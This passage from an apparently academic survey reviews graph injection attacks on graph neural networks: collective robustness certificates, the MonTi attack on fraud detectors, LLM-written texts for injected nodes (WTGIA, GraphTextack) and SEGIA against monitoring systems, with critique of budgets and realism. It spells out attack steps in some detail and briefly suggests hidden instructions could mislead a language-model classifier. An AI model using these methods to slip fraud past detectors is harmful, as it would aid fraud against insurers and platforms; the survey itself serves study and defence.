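The certificates above treat each target separately, so they allow the attacker to build a different graph for each. A real attacker has to fool all the targets with the same injected nodes. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) uses this restriction to obtain stronger guarantees.

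Suppose an attacker can inject one node with five links, and each of 100 targets changes its label only if the injected node links to it directly. If the defender checks each target separately, none can be certified, because the attacker could link to any of them. But the attacker can link to only five at once, so at least 95 predictions must stay the same. The defender can't tell which 95 those will be, so this guarantee is more useful to an operator who cares about overall accuracy than to a user who wants to know whether their own label is safe.

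In a real graph, the defender has to find the largest number of predictions that any permitted set of links could overturn. Each possible link is a yes-or-no choice, and some constraints multiply these choices together. This makes the exact problem NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. The collective method relaxes the problem into a linear program, which standard software can solve quickly. The relaxation gives the imagined attacker extra options, such as fractional links, so it may overestimate the damage but cannot underestimate it. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* reports that the method certifies a significantly larger share of nodes than existing approaches, and against larger attacks.

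### Certified budgets and attack budgets

The certificate's ten injected nodes, with five links each, add 50 links to Cora-ML. NIPA's smallest attack on that graph used 28 nodes and about 159 links. On Cora, the attacks in Chen and colleagues' study could use 60 nodes and 1,200 links, which is 24 times the certificate's 50 links.

Higher deletion rates can narrow this gap but not close it. The table gives the largest number of injected nodes that the cautious formula could certify for a single target when the vote is unanimous and the defender deletes 90% of nodes and 90% of the remaining links.

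| Links per injected node | Most injected nodes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68 |
| 5 | 16 |
| 20 | 7 |
| 100 | 6 |

At these rates, a real target with five links keeps at least one of them in only about one copy in 200. The defender cannot tell real nodes from injected ones, so stronger protection also removes more of the information that makes a graph model useful. TDGIA injects 500 nodes with 88 links each into the KDD Cup graph. To certify a single prediction against them at the same link deletion rate, the defender would have to delete about 99.9% of the nodes in every copy.

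## Attacks on fraud detectors, text graphs and monitoring systems

Most of the results so far come from citation graphs, where an attacker can publish a paper and cite anything. Attackers have less freedom in other graphs. A fraud detector may link two reviews because they rate the same product, whether or not the reviewers intended the link, and a document's features depend on words that somebody has to write.

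### Fraud gangs and MonTi

A fraud detector labels each node fraudulent or benign, and the attacker wants certain fraudulent nodes to be labelled benign. Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, study attackers who work in gangs, such as a group that posts fake reviews under several names. Their attack, MonTi, tries to get all of a gang's fraudulent nodes labelled benign at once. They tested it on three graphs.

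| | GossipCop-S | YelpChi | LifeIns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A node is | A news article | A product review | A medical insurance claim |
| Nodes | 16,488 | 45,900 | 122,792 |
| Fraudulent nodes | 3,898 | 6,656 | 1,264 |
| Two nodes share a link if | Several users tweeted both | They have the same author, or the same product and either the same rating or the same month | They meet criteria set by experts |
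| Average gang in the test set | 11.6 nodes | 4.9 nodes | 5.5 nodes |
| Average budget per gang | 52 nodes, 2,356 links | 25 nodes, 2,120 links | 19 nodes, 130 links |

The attacker can inject three to five nodes for every fraudulent one. On GossipCop-S, each injected node has 45 links on average, which is not conspicuously many because the average real article has about 470.

MonTi is a black-box evasion attack. The attacker sees the graph and some of its labels but sends the victim model no queries. The attack works as follows:

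1. Train a surrogate model on the graph.
2. Collect the nodes within two links of the gang, and use a learned score to keep at most 128 of them as candidates.
3. Give the gang, the candidates and the injected nodes to a transformer, a network in which every item in a list can influence the vectors of all the others.
4. Turn the resulting vectors of the injected nodes into features within the range of the real data.
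5. Score each possible link by the similarity between the two nodes' vectors. Give every injected node its best link to a gang member, then spend the remaining links on the highest scores anywhere.

Features and links come from the same vectors, so the attacker doesn't have to choose one before the other. The last step also lets injected nodes have different numbers of links. With three injected nodes and nine links, one node could get seven and the others one each.

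Training minimises the average over the gang of

$$\max\left(s_{\text{fraud}} - s_{\text{benign}},\; 0\right),$$

where the two terms are the surrogate's scores for a gang member. A member that already passes as benign adds nothing, so training concentrates on the others. Once trained, the network can attack new gangs in the same graph.

The next table gives the share of the gangs' fraudulent nodes that two specialised fraud detectors, CARE-GNN and GAGA, labelled benign. CARE-GNN selects neighbours by similarity. GAGA groups neighbours by their known labels, combines each group separately, and treats injected nodes as unlabelled. The surrogate was a GCN.

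| Attack | GossipCop-S, CARE-GNN | GossipCop-S, GAGA | YelpChi, CARE-GNN | YelpChi, GAGA | LifeIns, CARE-GNN | LifeIns, GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 48.02% | 21.68% | 29.79% | 28.00% | 16.42% | 15.68% |
| TDGIA | 55.17% | 24.59% | 30.08% | 28.23% | 18.34% | 23.38% |
| G-NIA | 60.67% | 25.76% | 34.81% | 28.83% | 15.89% | 17.13% |
| MonTi | 88.40% | 41.34% | 55.59% | 29.63% | 18.63% | 27.25% |

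On GossipCop-S, MonTi was much stronger than the older attacks, but it barely affected GAGA on YelpChi or CARE-GNN on LifeIns. Against PC-GNN, a third fraud detector, it reached 19.78% on LifeIns, slightly less than G2A2C's 20.08%.

The weak results on LifeIns seem to be due more to the design of the fraud detectors than to the dataset's binary features, which Choi and colleagues consider a partial cause. With the same features and surrogates of the same design as the victims, MonTi got 99.47% of the targets past an ordinary GCN and all of them past GAT. Matching surrogates raised the rates for the three fraud detectors only to between 20.64% and 35.03%.

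Using a surrogate with the same architecture as the target could weaken the attack. On YelpChi, MonTi raised CARE-GNN's rate to 55.59% with a GCN as surrogate but only to 31.92% with another CARE-GNN, probably because CARE-GNN either keeps or drops each neighbour, which gives poor gradients.

Some detectors are vulnerable even if the attacker cannot invent features. In a separate test on GossipCop-S, Choi and colleagues gave the injected nodes features copied from random real nodes. CARE-GNN then missed 78.18% of the targets, compared with 88.78% under the full attack. Copying was much less effective against GAGA, which missed 25.70% of the targets, compared with 43.70% under the full attack. Letting the number of links vary between injected nodes, one of MonTi's main innovations, added only one to two percentage points.

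Choi and colleagues also conclude that large gangs are especially dangerous. They measure a gang's size by counting its fraudulent nodes and their direct neighbours. MonTi raised GAGA's misclassification rate from 16.39% to 27.95% for gangs of up to ten nodes, and from 28.66% to 56.14% for gangs of more than 1,000. However, larger gangs could also inject more nodes, from one for the smallest gangs to at least 50 for the largest, so the comparison doesn't show whether size itself makes a gang harder to catch.

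The attack hardly affected the other test nodes. In GossipCop-S, CARE-GNN misclassified 18.72% of them before the attack and 18.65% after it. An operator who monitors only overall accuracy could easily miss an attack on a few gangs.

Overall accuracy can also hide an attack on fairness, such as NIFA, a node injection attack presented at NeurIPS 2024. Suppose a model labels 90% of users correctly in each of two equally large groups. If an attack changes these figures to 98% and 82%, overall accuracy is still 90%, but the second group now has nine times as many errors as the first.

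### Features that somebody has to write

Most attacks on citation graphs treat a document's features as numbers the attacker can set directly. In practice, the attacker would upload a text, and the defender would convert it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Many such lists within the permitted range don't correspond to any readable text.

Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Intruding with Words*, tested three ways of writing texts for injected nodes on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. The attacks are black-box and happen after training. The attacker sees the whole graph and the labels outside the test set. The defender embeds each text using either a bag of words, which records which of 500 common words appear, or GTR, a language model that turns the text into a unit-length vector.

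The first method optimises a GTR vector for damage and then uses another language model to search for a text with that vector. Injecting the optimised vectors directly could lower a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 87.19% to 31.14%. With the recovered texts, accuracy fell only to 71.35%, because the texts' actual vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.14 to the intended ones. Adding HAO, which rewards similarity to real neighbours, raised the similarity between actual and intended vectors to 0.67 and lowered accuracy to 65.77%, though the texts were still incoherent. HAO normally reduces the damage to an undefended model, but here it increased the damage because it kept the vectors closer to those of real texts, which made them easier to convert into text.

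The second method prompts GPT-3.5 to write papers meant to lower classification accuracy, for example on topics unrelated to the graph or on several of its topics at once. The papers are readable but do little harm. The strongest version left the GCN 80.78% accurate on Cora.

The third method, WTGIA, uses the bag of words. The attacker uses gradients to choose which words an injected document should contain, then asks a language model to write a text with those words. If the attacker runs the language model locally, they can also block the other words in the vocabulary. The attacker checks which chosen words are missing, asks for corrections, and keeps the version that contains the most chosen words.

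Lei and colleagues calculate how many harmful words such a document can contain without losing its link to a homophily defender. Suppose the target contains $k$ vocabulary words, the injected document may contain $m$, and the defender removes links with a cosine similarity of $c$ or less. If the two documents share $a$ words, their similarity is $a/\sqrt{km}$, so $a$ must exceed $c\sqrt{km}$. The other words can come from other classes, and their number is at most about

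$$m - c\sqrt{km}.$$

If the two documents each contain 18 vocabulary words and the threshold is 0.1, they need to share only two, which leaves 16 for the attack. At a threshold of 0.4, they must share eight. The formula treats words as independent, but a language model has to fit them all into a sensible text.

A longer list of words makes the bag-of-words vector more harmful, but the language model leaves more of them out to keep the text readable. On Cora and Citeseer, the attack worked best with about 10% of the vocabulary, or 50 words, and became weaker with longer lists. Requiring the text to stay on one of the graph's topics also weakened the attack. Lei and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Newer language models can probably fit more of the words into a readable text.

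The attacker also has to guess how the defender will convert the text into node features. The table shows a GCN's accuracy on Cora when the injected nodes have random links.

| Text of the injected nodes | Defender uses a bag of words | Defender uses GTR |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.48% | 87.19% |
| Recovered from GTR vectors | 84.85% | 66.70% |
| Written from chosen words (WTGIA) | 48.32% | 78.15% |

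Each attack lost most of its effect when the defender used the other embedding. WTGIA lowered accuracy by 38 points with the bag of words but by only 9 with GTR. Attacks that inject vectors directly avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker and defender use the same embedding.

A defender can also classify each paper with a language model instead of a graph neural network. Lei and colleagues tested this with and without giving the model the texts of neighbouring papers. On Cora, WTGIA lowered the model's accuracy from 78.64% to 74.81% when it received those texts. Without them, its accuracy on the clean graph was 67.90%. On Pubmed, its clean accuracy was 89.80% with or without the texts, so the defender could ignore the links without losing clean accuracy.

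Lei and colleagues chose the words to mislead a GCN, so these results don't show that language models are safe from injected text. Text with hidden instructions to the language model might do more harm.

### GraphTextack and copied documents

Some newer models use a language model to convert texts into vectors, which a graph neural network then processes. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026) presents a poisoning attack on such models that searches for links and features together. The attacker can query the victim model for prediction scores but has no access to its parameters and uses no surrogate model.

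The attack adds one node at a time through a genetic search like GANI's, but each candidate has a class as well as a set of links. The injected node's features come from a real node of that class. The search ranks the candidates by

$$\frac{\alpha}{|N_2|}\sum_{v \in N_2}\left|C_v - C'_v\right| + \beta\,\mathrm{PR}.$$

$N_2$ contains the nodes within two links of the injected node. $C_v$ and $C'_v$ are the model's highest class probabilities for node $v$ before and after the injection. PR is the injected node's PageRank, a measure of how central it is in the graph, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights.

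The first term is a poor measure of harm. If a candidate changes a node's two class probabilities from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.3 and 0.7, the node's label flips, but the candidate gets no credit because the highest probability is still 0.7. Yet the term rewards a candidate that makes the model more certain of a correct label. The search also measures the effect on a model that has already been trained, whereas a poisoning attack has to harm the model that the defender trains afterwards.

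The attack still lowered accuracy considerably. The table shows results for One-for-all, a graph model that uses language-model features, after training on graphs with 5% more nodes. The fourth column gives the strongest other attack that Ma and colleagues tested.

| Graph | No attack | Degree-proportional links | Best other attack | GraphTextack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.95% | 72.39% | 62.59% (Nettack) | 62.02% |
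| Pubmed | 71.65% | 50.97% | 43.10% (WTGIA) | 42.05% |
| WikiCS (Wikipedia articles) | 76.31% | 69.95% | 60.95% (WTGIA) | 61.35% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 75.44% | 69.27% | 66.67% (G2A2C) | 66.61% |
| ogbn-products | 83.51% | 75.29% | 69.51% (GANI) | 69.05% |

Ma and colleagues write that GraphTextack significantly outperforms 12 other attacks, but at this budget it came second on WikiCS, and its lead on three of the other graphs was less than 0.6 points, which is within the variation between runs. Direct access to the victim's scores seems to have helped little, since WTGIA and GANI came close using surrogate models. The Pubmed figures are also uncertain. In another table in the paper, the same model's clean accuracy is 76.23%, and its accuracy after the best text-only attack is 71.78%, which is slightly higher than the clean accuracy used here.

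Removing the PageRank term from the ranking changed accuracy on WikiCS by only 0.6 points, while removing the term for the change in probabilities weakened the attack by 5.5 points.

As described, GraphTextack copies a whole feature vector from a real document instead of writing new text, so its injected nodes avoid the readability problems that Lei and colleagues found. But an attacker would have to submit a copy of an existing document, or a paraphrase with nearly the same vector. A check for duplicates could catch the copy, and the paraphrase might not have the same effect.

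Foth and colleagues also reused real nodes in their fake-news experiments, where graph transformers classify whole graphs. They injected real users, with their features, from other graphs in the dataset, and the attack barely changed homophily. A defender looking for unusual profiles or dissimilar neighbours would have found little. To do the same on a live platform, an attacker would need to control established accounts or persuade their owners to take part, because new accounts lack the history of established ones.

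### Industrial monitoring and SEGIA

Graph models can also be used to detect faults and intrusions in factories and power grids. *Graph neural network-based fault diagnosis*, a 2021 review, gives the example of a chemical plant where each sensor is a node and the links represent interactions between sensors. An attacker might add a counterfeit sensor or register a device that doesn't exist.

Liang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Edge Node Injection Threats to GNN-Based Security Monitoring in Industrial Graph Systems*, argue that an injected device could make only a few connections because industrial networks restrict which devices may communicate. Their evasion attack, SEGIA, therefore gives each injected node a single link, to a target or to a node near the target.

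SEGIA creates an injected node's features by taking the features of real nodes up to two links from the target and passing them inwards through learned layers, so the attacker needs only that part of the graph to create them. The surrogate is a linear model that ignores links between dissimilar nodes, so features that would cause the injected node's link to be pruned do not help the attack. A separate reward, much like HAO, keeps the injected node similar to the node it links to.

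Liang and colleagues ran their main tests on ogbn-arxiv and samples of Reddit and ogbn-products. Despite the paper's title, they used no industrial data. The table gives misclassification rates for GNNGuard, a homophily defender.

| Attack | ogbn-products | Reddit | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20.10% | 18.39% | 29.09% |
| Best earlier attack | 39.21% | 52.22% | 50.57% |
| SEGIA | 75.85% | 75.66% | 73.45% |

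SEGIA's rates were 79% to 84% against FLAG, which uses adversarial training. But Liang and colleagues probably did not run all the earlier attacks themselves. After rounding, their nine figures for earlier attacks on GNNGuard with the Reddit sample match those Tao and colleagues published with CANA, but the rate without an attack differs. If Liang and colleagues reused those figures, SEGIA and the earlier attacks were tested on different trained models.

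A second comparison, on undefended models, has a similar problem. Liang and colleagues' figures for older attacks on Cora match Liu and colleagues' figures, which appear to be relative to the models' original performance. With 1% more nodes, the value was 0.877 after SEGIA and 0.956 after QUGIA. If 0.877 is ordinary accuracy, it is about what a good model achieves on Cora without an attack.

The budget also conflicts with the industrial scenario. Liang and colleagues describe an attacker who controls a small number of devices, but in the main tests SEGIA added 2,099 nodes to a graph of 10,494, 2,001 to one of 10,004 and 33,869 to one of 169,343, increasing each graph by a fifth. The single link limits how suspicious each device looks but does not limit how many are added. At this rate, a plant with 1,000 sensors would gain 200 new ones.

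The attack is also less effective when targets already have many neighbours. On the Computers graph, where nodes average about 36 links, GNNGuard misclassified only 8.36% of targets under SEGIA. Liang and colleagues give no rate without the attack, but the better basic homophily defender in Chen and colleagues' study misclassified 6.8% of nodes on the clean graph. Liang and colleagues reply that many industrial networks have few links by design, but they would need to test the attack on such a network to show that it works there.

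An attacker may have little opportunity to add nodes to a monitoring system with a fixed set of sensors. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes attacks on an industrial control system that include switching on pumps and falsifying tank-level sensor readings. These attacks changed the data or commands of existing devices, so they resemble graph modification more than node injection. Injection is more plausible in networks that new devices regularly join.

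### How realistic the assumptions are

MonTi, GraphTextack and the work of Lei and colleagues all assume that the attacker can see the graph. This is reasonable for citations and partly reasonable for reviews, which are public, but much less reasonable for insurance claims. At the insurer's request, Choi and colleagues do not publish further details of the LifeIns insurance data, and an outsider would know even less. A corrupt insurance agent might know more, although probably not the whole graph. Even with public data, the attacker has to guess how the defender builds the graph. For example, in GossipCop-S, Choi and colleagues kept mainly the 5% of links with the most shared engagement, so a few tweets might not create a link.

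These studies also let the attacker choose individual links, which the rules of a fraud graph may not allow. On YelpChi, a new five-star review is linked to every other five-star review of the same product and to every review of that product from the same month. No real user has to accept these links. The attacker can choose the product, rating and date, but can't pick 83 neighbours and avoid the rest, and so loses much of the control that MonTi relies on.

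On a social network, an injected node can form a link only if the other user accepts its friend request. If each request has a 30% chance of success, a node designed for three particular links gets all three only 2.7% of the time. The attacker could send more requests, but would then have to adapt the node's features to whichever users accepted.

Queries are a particular problem for GraphTextack. Ma and colleagues call its queries lightweight, which is true if the attacker has a private copy of the model. On a live platform, the attacker would have to add a node and later remove it for each trial, as with G2A2C. A search with 20 candidates and 20 generations could need 400 trials per injected node, so adding 5% more nodes to Cora would take about 54,000 trials. MonTi and SEGIA avoid this problem by using surrogate models.

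Applications differ most in how much control the attacker has over features. An attacker can write any review text but cannot give a new account years of purchases. A counterfeit sensor can report any number, but its readings may have to agree with those of other sensors that measure the same process. SEGIA can keep each value within its normal range, but this doesn't guarantee that the values are physically consistent with one another.

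MonTi, GraphTextack, SEGIA and the attacks by Lei and colleagues were all tested on stored datasets, not live systems. The LifeIns dataset comes closest to a real deployment because it contains an insurer's own claims. But Choi and colleagues trained the fraud detectors themselves, so their tests leave out the insurer's other checks, such as staff who review suspicious claims.
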